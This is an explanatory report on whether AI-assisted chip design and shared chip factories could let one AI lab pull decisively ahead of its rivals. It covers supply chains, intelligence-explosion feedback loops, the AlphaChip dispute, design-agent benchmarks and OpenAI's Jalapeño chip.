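# AI-designed chips and shared chip factories: could better hardware help one AI lab outrun its rivals?

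## How AI chips are made, and why one lab's lead might depend on them

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic for neural networks, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (labs, for short), need enormous numbers of these chips. The labs rely on a long chain of other companies to make the chips, and most of those companies serve several labs at once.

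Suppose one lab has a software lead, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods than its rivals. Could it use its AI to design better chips, train better AI on them, and repeat until its rivals could no longer restrain it or catch up, even by working together? We call this outcome "escape." Or would the suppliers it shares with its rivals hold it back, by limiting how many chips it gets or by selling the same improvement to everyone?

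### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation a lab can run, which depends on how many chips it has and how good they are. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 because developers ran more chips in parallel, trained for longer and bought better chips. Most of that growth came from higher spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these trends would increase compute a little over fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better chips supplied about a quarter of the increase, though this estimate is rough because the trends cover different years.

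Software also matters, because a better training method lets a lab reach the same capability with less computation, or a higher capability with the same amount. The usual way to measure hardware and software together is effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software.

A better chip widens a software lead only to the extent that rivals cannot buy it, match it or outspend it. Suppose labs A and B each own 100,000 identical chips, and A's software gets three times as much out of each one. A then has the effective compute of 300,000 chips running B's software, a lead of three to one. A's AI then designs a chip that is 50% faster, and A replaces all its old chips. If only A can get the new chip, A's effective compute rises to 450,000 chips and its lead widens to 4.5 to one. If B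 can buy it too, B rises to 150,000 and the lead returns to three to one. Even without the new chip, B could reach 150,000 by buying 50,000 more of the old ones.

The simple multiplication may understate how much hardware matters, because some software improvements help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that over ten years software multiplied effective compute by more than 10,000, while compute itself contributed a factor of ten million. The paper's own experiments suggest that the two contributions are hard to separate. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so its advantage grew about fourfold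 with 30 times the compute.

The paper extrapolates from these small experiments across five orders of magnitude, so the size of the effect at the frontier is very uncertain. But if the effect is real, a lab with a software lead needs a growing supply of compute to keep extending that lead, which gives it a strong reason to care about chips.

### One chip, from first plan to data centre

A chip begins as an architecture, which is a plan for how many arithmetic units it will have, how much memory will sit beside them, and how data will travel between the two. AI labs can help design it because they know how their models will use the hardware. When OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, it said its engineers had shaped the architecture around the memory traffic and serving patterns of language models. Jalapeño is for inference, which means running finished models for users rather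 than training new ones. It is a custom chip, meaning one that a company designs mainly for its own use. Nvidia, by contrast, sells merchant chips, which have to suit many buyers.

Engineers then write out the circuit in a hardware description language, code that specifies what each block of the chip does at every tick of its clock. Design software translates this code into a network of logic gates. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of these programs, called electronic design automation (EDA) tools.

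In physical layout, engineers use software to place the network's billions of transistors on a few square centimetres of silicon and run wires between them so that signals arrive on time and no spot overheats. Packing the gates closely shortens the wires, which saves power, but leaves less room for them. The layout must follow the rules of one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as TSMC's 3-nanometre family. TSMC, based in Taiwan, is a foundry, a company that manufactures the chips its customers design. Moving a layout to another foundry's node takes a good deal of redesign, so a chip company commits itself to a manufacturer well before production begins.

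Engineers check the design throughout this process. They simulate the circuit to see whether it computes the right answers, confirm that every signal arrives on time, and compare the finished layout with the intended circuit. They are thorough because they can't patch silicon the way programmers patch code, and a serious fault found later can require another manufacturing run.

A lab can share the design work with another company. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI did the core design, while Broadcom, a chip company with long experience in networking hardware, supplied expertise in connectivity and other areas. OpenAI also credits Broadcom with the silicon implementation, which turns a design into something a factory can make.

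Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the foundry. The foundry prepares masks, which are plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Its fab (a chip factory) uses them to print the circuit onto wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. For each layer, machines coat the wafer, project the pattern onto it with light, and etch it. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print with it. TSMC makes OpenAI's chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Nvidia uses both TSMC and Samsung.

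Cutting up the wafer produces bare processors, called dies. A die needs very fast memory very close by, or it would spend much of its time waiting for data. Advanced packaging joins processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one unit with short, dense connections between them; TSMC sells this service as CoWoS. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung make nearly all HBM, and NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists all three as suppliers.

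Manufacturers test the dies before packaging, since a faulty processor would waste the expensive memory attached to it. They test the whole unit afterwards. Other contractors mount the working units on boards and the boards in racks. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet do this kind of work for Nvidia, and Celestica does it for OpenAI. The new chips add no computing capacity until a data centre has installed the racks and connected them to power, cooling and a network.

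### Why so few chip companies own a factory

Nvidia owns no fabs, even though its revenue reached $215.9 billion in its 2026 financial year. According to its annual report, contracting out manufacturing lets it avoid many of the costs and risks of running factories and concentrate on design, quality, marketing and customer support. A modern fab costs billions of dollars and recovers that money only if it stays busy. One designer's orders rise and fall with the success of its products, but a foundry can keep its fabs busy by pooling orders from hundreds of designers.

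TSMC built its business on this pooling. Morris Chang founded it in 1987 with what TSMC's *Company Profile* calls an "exclusive focus on manufacturing its customers' products", which also meant a designer could hand over its plans without helping a competitor. In 2025 the company made 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

As a result, the industry is very concentrated. TSMC had 69.9% of global foundry sales in 2025, or $122.54 billion, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Samsung came second with $12.63 billion. TSMC spent 6.5% of its revenue on research and development that year. That is about $8 billion, well over half of Samsung's foundry revenue. A newcomer would have to match that spending before it had any customers to pay for it.

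A lab that designs its own chip removes Nvidia from one part of the supply chain but still depends on the foundry, the memory makers and ASML. Labs design custom chips to secure more computing capacity, cut costs and depend less on Nvidia, as Axios reported, and the practice is spreading. Google has its TPU line, Amazon and Microsoft have their own chips, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking to build one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). OpenAI still relies on Nvidia too, since it needs other companies' chips for training. Nvidia warns its shareholders that competitors may interfere with its access to foundry capacity when supply is short.

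### Three feedback loops

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument concerns design and leaves open who would build the better machines, or with what equipment. It also predicts a gap between machines and people, while this report is about a gap between one lab and its rivals.

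*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three loops by what the AI improves.

| Loop | What AI improves | Whose work AI would take over | Who has power over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Researchers and engineers at AI labs | Owners of existing chips and algorithms |
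| Chip technology | The quality of chips, with no new factories | Researchers at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and similar firms | The same owners, plus the chip industry indirectly |
| Chip production | The number of chips | The people who mine materials and who build and run fabs | All of these, plus much of the wider industrial base |

In each case, the improvement gives AI developers more effective compute, which they use to train better AI, and that AI then works on the same problem. The gains from the loops also add together, because software research would continue while AI worked on chips.

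The three authors expect the software loop to start first. Labs can watch their own engineers at work to collect the data needed to automate them, and software experiments don't need a laboratory. But much of the knowledge behind chip manufacturing is held by specialists at other companies, who teach it to their apprentices, and testing an idea often means making something physical. A developer in a hurry would therefore use up the quick software gains first, then turn to chip designs that existing factories can print, and only later to improvements that require new equipment.

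That last distinction falls inside the chip technology loop, and for a lab hoping to outrun its rivals it may matter more than the boundaries between the loops. A lab can design a processor itself and keep the design, but ASML would have to build a better lithography machine, and a foundry would have to install it in its fabs, where it would print chips for other customers too. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill conclude that power would be more widely spread if AI progress came to depend on chip technology than if software alone were enough. They reason from who owns what today, which seems sound, but a lab with by far the best AI might offer a supplier privileged use of it in return for priority access to the supplier's output.

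### A loop, a fast loop, and a private one

People who worry about or hope for AI-designed chips often treat three separate claims as one: that a hardware loop exists, that it is fast, and that one lab can keep the benefits to itself.

Some loop does exist, since engineers have for decades designed new computers with software running on older ones. Now AI does part of the designing. OpenAI reports that AI helped optimise Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing power into the chip. The company also describes a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure leads to better models, then to more customers and revenue, then to better infrastructure again. Much of that cycle depends on sales, however, and would work even if humans had designed the whole chip. And because Jalapeño runs finished models, it helps to train the next one only indirectly, for instance by earning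 money or by freeing other chips for training.

The loop's speed depends on how much AI improves each chip, whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and how long a design takes to become working hardware. Even a real loop could add so little per turn that ordinary spending on more chips would matter far more. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think the chip technology loop would more likely than not produce accelerating progress, but they have in mind AI that does all of the semiconductor industry's research, which is far beyond a chip team with good AI assistants.

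Even a very fast loop between better AI and better chips need not favour the lab whose AI drives it. If Nvidia uses that lab's AI to design a better chip for general sale, any lab with the money can buy it. If TSMC uses the AI to improve a process node, any customer that designs chips for that node can benefit. OpenAI says AI-assisted design could lower the cost of compute across the industry, which would help its rivals too. The lab's best chance of keeping a gain is a custom chip that nobody else can use, and that gain lasts only while a foundry will make enough of the chips and rivals have nothing as good.

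## What AI contributes to chip design

AI can help with chips in three ways. It can shorten the design process, for example from three years to one. It can produce a better chip on the same process node, for instance by shortening the wires. It can also help a foundry develop a better process node.

Most of the evidence so far is about AI making chip design faster. Claims that it makes chips better come largely from simulations and prototypes, and chip designers have argued for years about the best known of these claims, Google's for AlphaChip. Foundries have used AI to speed up some of the calculations behind new process nodes, but there is little public evidence that it has made the nodes better.

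Faster design could still matter a lot. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* estimates that a design for a 5- or 3-nanometre node takes 18 to 36 months, that a 3-nanometre design costs $600–650 million, and that human labour accounts for roughly 50–70% of design costs. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, which wants to cut these figures, so it has some reason to pick high ones. If AI did all that labour for free, it would save at most about $455 million per design, which is small beside Nvidia's yearly revenue. The time saved is probably worth more than the money, because a team that can design an AI chip in six months instead of three years can guess much better what models people will be running when the design is finished.

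### Architecture

Engineers judge an architecture by running test programs on a simulation of it, so AI agents (language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) can propose a design and revise it based on its scores. In November 2026, a startup announced Frostbite, a general-purpose processor with an architecture designed by such agents. In tests before manufacture, it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional in-order core, according to Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*.

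People still decided what the processor should be good at. They picked 25 test programs and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). On the other 15, the advantage fell to 3.83x. Some of the gain therefore came from fitting the design to the ten tuning programs, but most of it carried over to the rest.

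If the result holds up in a manufactured chip, the gain is a better chip as well as a faster design process. But an in-order core, which executes instructions strictly in sequence, is about the simplest kind of processor, and fast commercial ones are much more elaborate. AI chips are also harder to improve, because Nvidia, Google and others have spent years making them more efficient. I wouldn't expect the same method to produce a fourfold gain there, and Frostbite gives no evidence either way.

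### Writing and checking the circuit

Agents have made the clearest progress in writing circuit descriptions. An agent reads a specification in English, writes the circuit in a hardware description language, runs it in a simulator, reads the error messages and tries again. This task suits language models, as programming does, because software can check each attempt quickly and automatically.

That verdict is only as reliable as the tests behind it. A testbench is a program that feeds inputs to the circuit and checks the outputs against the correct ones. Engineers track its coverage, the share of the code and intended behaviours that the tests exercise. For critical parts they also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input.

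Agents can now solve nearly all of the older benchmarks. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5.3 that solved every problem in VerilogEval, RTLLM-2.0 and nine categories of CVDP, a larger collection from Nvidia. It also solved all of ChipBench, if we include a task whose specification and tests disagreed. The CVDP problems cover much of an engineer's daily work, including modifying and reusing existing circuits, finding bugs, and writing tests for somebody else's design.

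AI models still make more mistakes on harder circuit-design problems. In *BEHAVE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra got 95.7–99.4% of circuits right at the first submission on three existing benchmarks, but 85.0% on the paper's own set. Models that were good at writing circuits were uneven at writing tests with high coverage, which is a worry if the same model does both jobs. As a remedy, *BEHAVE* has the agent first write an ordinary program that computes what the circuit should compute, then check the circuit against that program. With a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, this worked better than writing the circuit directly.

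Real projects also include tasks with no clear end point. A bug fix is complete when the tests pass, but an engineer can always try to make a circuit a little smaller or faster. *CLOSER-Bench* (2026) notes that improving a circuit in this open-ended way can be much harder for agents than repairing it. Checks also take longer than in software. A programmer's tests might take seconds, but for accelerator parts such as the attention step of a language model, *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) allows up to 75 minutes for one circuit simulation and 90 minutes for synthesis and layout.

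In October 2026 Nvidia and ChipAgents, a startup that sells design agents, released a benchmark on which the best agent scored only 16.6%. That agent ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents' chief executive says the benchmark is harder than earlier ones because it covers the whole design flow, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*, a Chinese news item based on that story. Benchmark makers choose hard tasks to leave room for improvement, so the score is weak evidence of how much of a real project agents can do. But scores of 100% on circuit-writing problems and 16.6% on the whole flow suggest that agents can handle many of the pieces but often fail to complete a whole design.

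Some companies report going much further. Architect Labs, another startup, announced in August 2026 that its AI system had designed and verified an AI accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification that two human architects wrote. Redwood runs language models on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits that engineers can use to test designs before manufacture.

*一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, an article in the Chinese semiconductor publication 半导体行业观察, reports that the tests covered more than 95% of the code and intended functions of every block. Architect Labs says it found no hardware faults when it moved the design from simulation to the FPGA. The company also says that a Redwood made on Samsung's 8-nanometre process would deliver 1.75 times the throughput and 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, which is made on the same process.

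Those comparisons are projections from measurements on the FPGA, so they are weaker evidence of a better chip on the same node than tests of manufactured silicon would be. The Jetson is also a small computer for robots and drones, very different from the chips that train frontier models. The two-week design time is more informative. Architect Labs can change the specification and have new, verified hardware running within 48 hours, unless it has to check the whole chip together, which takes longer because it must wait for the design software to finish. As agents get faster at writing designs, this older software may become the bottleneck.

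Architect Labs also describes a small-scale version of the chip technology loop. It ran AI models on Redwood, and they found ways to improve the accelerator's timing and the code that runs on it. Architect Labs gives no figures for the improvement, so the demonstration doesn't show whether such a loop would have much effect.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's TPU

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically, and keeps the best ones as starting points for further changes. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues describe using it on an arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplication unit of the TPU, Google's own AI chip. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a way to remove some unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the new version still gave correct results, and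 Google planned to include it in an upcoming TPU.

This improved a chip on its existing process node, but apparently only very slightly. The paper gives no figure for the area or power saved, and ordinary synthesis software independently found the same saving at a later step.

AlphaEvolve has done more to improve code for chips Google already has. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied it to a form of encryption that lets computers work on data without decrypting it. On a TPU v5e, one operation became 1.31 times as fast and another 1.18 times. The larger gain came mainly from splitting one block of data into two, which happened to let the compiler make better use of the chip's fast registers.

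These speed-ups don't require new chips to be designed or manufactured, so a lab can deploy them on every suitable chip it owns as soon as they pass their tests. Because they raise effective compute through software, an assessment of the lab's lead should group them with better training methods. Counting them as evidence of a hardware loop would overstate how much of the lab's gains came from better chips.

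### How AlphaChip lays out a circuit

AlphaChip is the main example of AI shaping large, commercially important AI chips over several generations. It works on an early part of physical layout, deciding where to place the macros in each section of a chip. Macros are large ready-made components such as memory arrays. Each section also contains a far greater number of standard cells, which are small groups of logic gates. Poor macro placement can lengthen wires across the whole section, and no known method reliably finds the best arrangement in a reasonable time.

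AlphaChip treats the problem as a game for one player. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, set out the moves. The program first divides the area into a grid and bundles the standard cells into clusters. In Google's version of Ariane, an open processor design that both sides of the later dispute have used, this turns 83,000 cells into 799 clusters. A neural network then places the 133 macros one at a time, each in the centre of a grid square. When the last macro is down, a simpler algorithm spreads the clusters around them, and the program scores the finished layout:

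cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Wire length is an estimate of how much wire the layout will need. Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how crowded the wires will be. The reward is the negative of the cost. On Google's Ariane, for example, one AlphaChip layout scored 0.092 for wire length, 0.509 for density and 0.829 for congestion, which gives a cost of 0.761 and a reward of −0.761. The network plays many such games, and reinforcement learning adjusts it so that it more often makes the moves that led to higher rewards.

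The formula is a stand-in for what engineers want: a fast, small chip that uses little power. Commercial design software needs hours more to estimate those qualities for a layout, which is too slow for a network that has to learn from thousands of layouts.

The network can also apply what it learned from earlier chips, whereas older methods start each layout from scratch. Google pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks before giving it new ones. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that an untrained network needed 48 hours on Ariane to approach the quality that a pre-trained one reached in six.

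Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. It also used 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres. The TPU team took some persuading. Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* that they knew little about chip design at first and kept revising the method to meet the TPU engineers' needs.

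In May 2020 the team ran a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by final quality, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three; against another it won 15, lost one and tied four. Its layouts also came first more often than those made by human experts. This is decent evidence that AlphaChip gave Google better layouts on the same process node in 2020, although the rankings don't measure how much faster or more efficient the whole TPU became.

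### The dispute over AlphaChip

The team reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat human ones on all key measures. In 2022, a second group at Google found that simulated annealing, a decades-old technique, did better. It makes random changes to a layout and keeps the good ones, along with some bad ones early on so that it doesn't get stuck. Google reviewed the study, decided that its data didn't support its conclusions, and declined to publish it. In 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce AlphaChip and reported that it again fell short. Igor Markov, a co-author of the unpublished Google study, then combined the two critiques in *Communications of the ACM* and accused the *Nature* authors of cherry-picking and misreporting.

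According to Goldie and colleagues, *Nature* attached an editor's note to the paper in September 2023, had it reviewed again, and a year later removed the note and published an addendum that upheld the work. In their reply to the critics, they deny any misconduct and point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Their own interest is at least as large, since two of the three later founded a chip-design company on the strength of AlphaChip. Kahng helped write the rival placement program that the *Nature* paper had used as a baseline.

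The reply's technical objections were stronger. Cheng and colleagues had skipped pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compare this to testing a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. Cheng and colleagues had also used 26 processes to collect experience, compared with 512 in the *Nature* paper, stopped the training too early, and tested on 45- and 12-nanometre designs when Google was working at 7 nanometres and below.

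Cheng and colleagues redid the work, and a peer-reviewed engineering journal accepted the new version in 2025. They started from the pre-trained network that Google had released in August 2024, trained for twice as long as Google suggests, and added 7-nanometre designs. They still used 256 collecting processes, but according to Google's guidance, more would mainly save time. On Google's Ariane, they got a better score than Google's published reference result, so it is hard to argue that they ran the program badly.

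AlphaChip still did worse in most comparisons. Across nine combinations of chip design and manufacturing process, annealing scored better on the optimization objective in six and had shorter final wiring in seven, although AlphaChip had better total timing in six. Cadence's commercial tool produced the shortest wiring in eight. On one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900, and Cadence's tool fewer than three.

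The scoring formula seems to be part of the problem. On a 7-nanometre version of BlackParrot, a four-core processor, AlphaChip's layout scored 0.908 and a human expert's scored 1.186, where lower is better. But after full routing, the human layout had 27% less wire. Its slowest signal missed the 850-picosecond deadline by 89 picoseconds, while AlphaChip's missed it by 201, so the human version could have run at a roughly 12% higher clock speed. In tests on 30 Ariane layouts, the score had almost no correlation with final timing.

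The new study also casts some doubt on whether training on earlier chips helps with new ones. On Ariane, the pre-trained network took about as long to reach a good layout as an untrained one. But on a design four times larger, the pre-trained network produced a usable layout and the untrained one failed to.

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outside group that had published a reproduction of the *Nature* results. Goldie and colleagues reply that another team inside Google reproduced them before releasing the code. Both sides could be largely right, because they tested different things. Google trained AlphaChip on some TPU blocks and used it on others, and its engineers kept choosing the results for chips that are very important to the company. Cheng and colleagues tested the public version on open designs. I think the evidence supports the claim that AlphaChip is useful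 inside Google, but not the stronger claim that it generally beats the best conventional software.

For a lab trying to pull ahead, the size of the differences between placement tools may matter more than which tool wins. In the retest, the total power of chips laid out by AlphaChip and by Cadence's tool differed by at most about 8%, and usually by less than 5%. Better placement can also raise clock speeds, as BlackParrot shows. But if good methods are this close, a lab with a brilliant new one should expect to gain a few percent from placement, and would need many other improvements to double a chip's performance.

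### AI in commercial design software

Most chip companies will get their design AI from the firms that already sell them design software. In September 2026, Synopsys presented Autopilot, a set of seven specialised agents that work alongside a customer's own models and data. It planned a general release by the end of the year (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Cadence has an agent called ChipStack, and Siemens has added agents to its verification software, Questa One (*Between Spark and Silicon*, 2026). Cadence also advertises what it calls a fully autonomous virtual engineer, powered by Nvidia.

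Nvidia supplies these companies and also designs chips itself. SiliconANGLE reported in *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) that Nvidia uses AI agents alongside its own Vera processors in chip design. It also offers a language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, that customers can train further on their own designs and run in-house, so they don't have to show the designs to anyone.

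Vendors report large speedups for individual kinds of calculation. With Nvidia's tools, Cadence sped up its simulations of physical effects 20-fold, and Siemens made its Solido software ten times as fast, according to 快科技's *英伟达推出自主AI工程师* (2026), a Chinese technology report. But if a simulation takes up 5% of a project, making it 20 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. Gains for whole projects are harder to find, though OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip in half the typical time, according to Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*.

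Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell their chip design tools to nearly everyone, so a lab would need better tools than theirs to design chips faster than its rivals.

### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini launched Ricursive Intelligence in December 2025 to attempt the full chip technology loop. They aim to cut chip design from years to weeks, according to Peddie in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. By January 2026 the company had raised $335 million and was valued at $4 billion, with fewer than ten employees. Nvidia's venture arm took part in the latest round, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Ricursive.

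Ricursive plans first to speed up chip design for other companies. But if it can design chips very quickly, Goldie asked, "why not just use that ourselves?" VKTR quotes her as saying that doing so could speed progress towards superintelligence. Ricursive might then change from a supplier to many companies into a lab with a private design advantage, although it would still need someone to manufacture its chips.

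Ricursive Intelligence's most visible product so far is a language model. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a general-purpose system that the company trained from scratch for $32 million, and reports that an internal variant powers its design platform. It gives strong results for programming but none for chip design. Ricursive has not publicly delivered a chip, so "years to weeks" remains an aim. Redwood's two weeks suggest that this aim isn't absurd, at least for writing and verifying a fairly small accelerator, but a leading data-centre chip is far larger and its designers also have to complete the physical layout.

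### Better process nodes

To make a better node, a foundry has to find new materials, new transistor shapes and new ways of printing them, as well as have a better design. AI and faster computers can help with the calculations. Light blurs the pattern it projects at these scales, so engineers compute distorted mask shapes that will print correctly. 快科技 reports that Samsung made this computation 20 times as fast with Nvidia's cuLitho software, and that Samsung and TSMC both used another Nvidia program to speed up quantum chemistry calculations, which predict how materials behave, by up to 50-fold.

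Much of that speed comes from moving old calculations onto graphics processors, and is hard to credit to AI. The extra speed may let a foundry consider more materials or finish masks sooner, but the foundry must still test the promising materials on real wafers, using a limited number of machines. The published figures don't show that its transistors have become smaller, faster or cheaper as a result.

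## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, from first design to data centre

Jalapeño is the best-documented case of a leading lab using its own models to design a chip for its own use. The design is ambitious for a first attempt. Its main die is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, the chip uses HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and OpenAI installs it in racks of 128. OpenAI has published benchmarks and described what its models changed, and outside analysts have watched the chip run. That is enough to estimate how much AI sped up this chip's design and how much it improved the result.

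### How long it took

OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from "initial design" to tape-out in nine months, and believes that no advanced custom chip has done so faster. At Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip engineers, OpenAI's speakers counted from the first circuit description, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). But the team had already been working for some time. In *OpenAI Jalapeño: Better Than Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025.

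Both counts can be right, since nine months before November 2025 is February 2025, and OpenAI had an architecture concept by late 2024. According to techyes' *Openai custom hardware amd nvidia ai chips* (2024), Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had about 20 people on the project and had secured manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team | SemiAnalysis |
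| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | ServeTheHome |
| About February 2025 | First circuit description | Counted back from tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | SemiAnalysis |
| June 2026 | OpenAI announces the chip; samples run its models at the intended speed and power | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | First benchmarks; a revised version is in the fab | SemiAnalysis |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment, with a limited number of systems | Axios |
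| Late 2027 | TSMC delivers most of the planned output | SemiAnalysis |

Two other uses of "nine months" are easy to confuse with this one. In the summary of its June announcement, OpenAI gives nine months as the time from "design to production", but in the text below it refers to tape-out, and only tape-out fits the other dates. SemiAnalysis also says the August benchmarks came nine months into the programme, meaning nine months after tape-out.

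Designing a custom chip from scratch typically takes one and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeno inference processor*. By OpenAI's count of nine months, the team saved nine to 15 months, which fits the claim that it halved the usual time. By SemiAnalysis's count of 16 months, it saved two to eight. Which count is the right one to compare depends on whether the typical figure includes hiring a team and choosing an architecture, and Tom's Hardware doesn't specify. An established chip company would already have the team, so using the 16-month count is slightly unfair to OpenAI.

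Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* makes a more important objection, that a nine-month tape-out is not a nine-month product. After tape-out OpenAI still had to test the silicon, get enough working chips from each wafer, build the racks and write the software. It also ordered a revised version, B0, which SemiAnalysis expects to do about 25% more work per watt than the first version, A0. From the first hiring to the bulk of the chips will take a little over three years, and the famous nine months are less than a quarter of that. (A later section covers why the other stages take so long.)

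### What OpenAI's models changed in the circuits

OpenAI gave its fullest account on 18 November 2026 in a report called *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes the improvements to Jalapeño as expert-level. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025, and even this fairly old model found things to improve in the two parts of the chip that do most of the arithmetic. These are the matrix engine, which multiplies large tables of numbers, and the vector units, which do the simpler calculations in between, such as adding two lists of numbers.

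The models reworked the vector units' adders, multipliers and the logic that converts between number formats, and rearranged the steps so the circuit stored fewer intermediate results. They also redesigned the circuits in the matrix engine that multiply and add low-precision numbers. One new multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder was also about 15% smaller but still took two cycles.

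The savings were smaller for whole units. In August, OpenAI put them at 10% of the matrix engine's area and 8% of the vector units', according to SemiAnalysis. In November, OpenAI gave figures of 10% and 13%. It may have been measuring different things, since the later figures cover only standard cells. If the vector units also contain a lot of memory that the models didn't change, a 13% saving in gates could be an 8% saving overall. OpenAI says tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

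The most striking figure from Hot Chips is a 56% improvement over a human baseline, which ServeTheHome reports for a multiplier for BF16, a 16-bit number format. ServeTheHome calls this a gain in "PPA" (power, performance and area) but doesn't say how the three were combined, so the figure is harder to interpret and can't simply be added to the savings in area. OpenAI may have multiplied area by delay. A multiplier with 85% of the area and half the delay would then score 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, an improvement of 57.5%. That is close to 56%, but the November multiplier may not be the one reported at Hot Chips.

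The die can't get any bigger, so the space freed by these savings is valuable. If OpenAI filled it with more of the same circuits, a 10% smaller matrix engine would allow about 11% more matrix arithmetic. But the chip would not serve 11% more users, because extra arithmetic circuits help mainly with the first of the two stages in which a language model handles a request. The model first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory.

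The specifications also suggest that Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits are good but not exceptional. The revised chip can perform 13.4 quadrillion low-precision operations a second at 700 watts, or about 19 trillion per watt. By SemiAnalysis's figures, one die of Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, performs 17.5 quadrillion at 900 to 1,150 watts, or 15 to 19 trillion per watt. Jalapeño therefore only matches Rubin's most efficient setting, though the two chips use slightly different number formats. If AI had given OpenAI a large private advantage in circuit design, it ought to show up in this comparison.

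### Programming the chip

The chip also needs kernels, the small programs that carry out each step of a model. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. The comparison covers selected parts of one model, GPT-OSS: attention and the "mixture of experts" layers, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks. The whole model probably sped up by less, and OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise.

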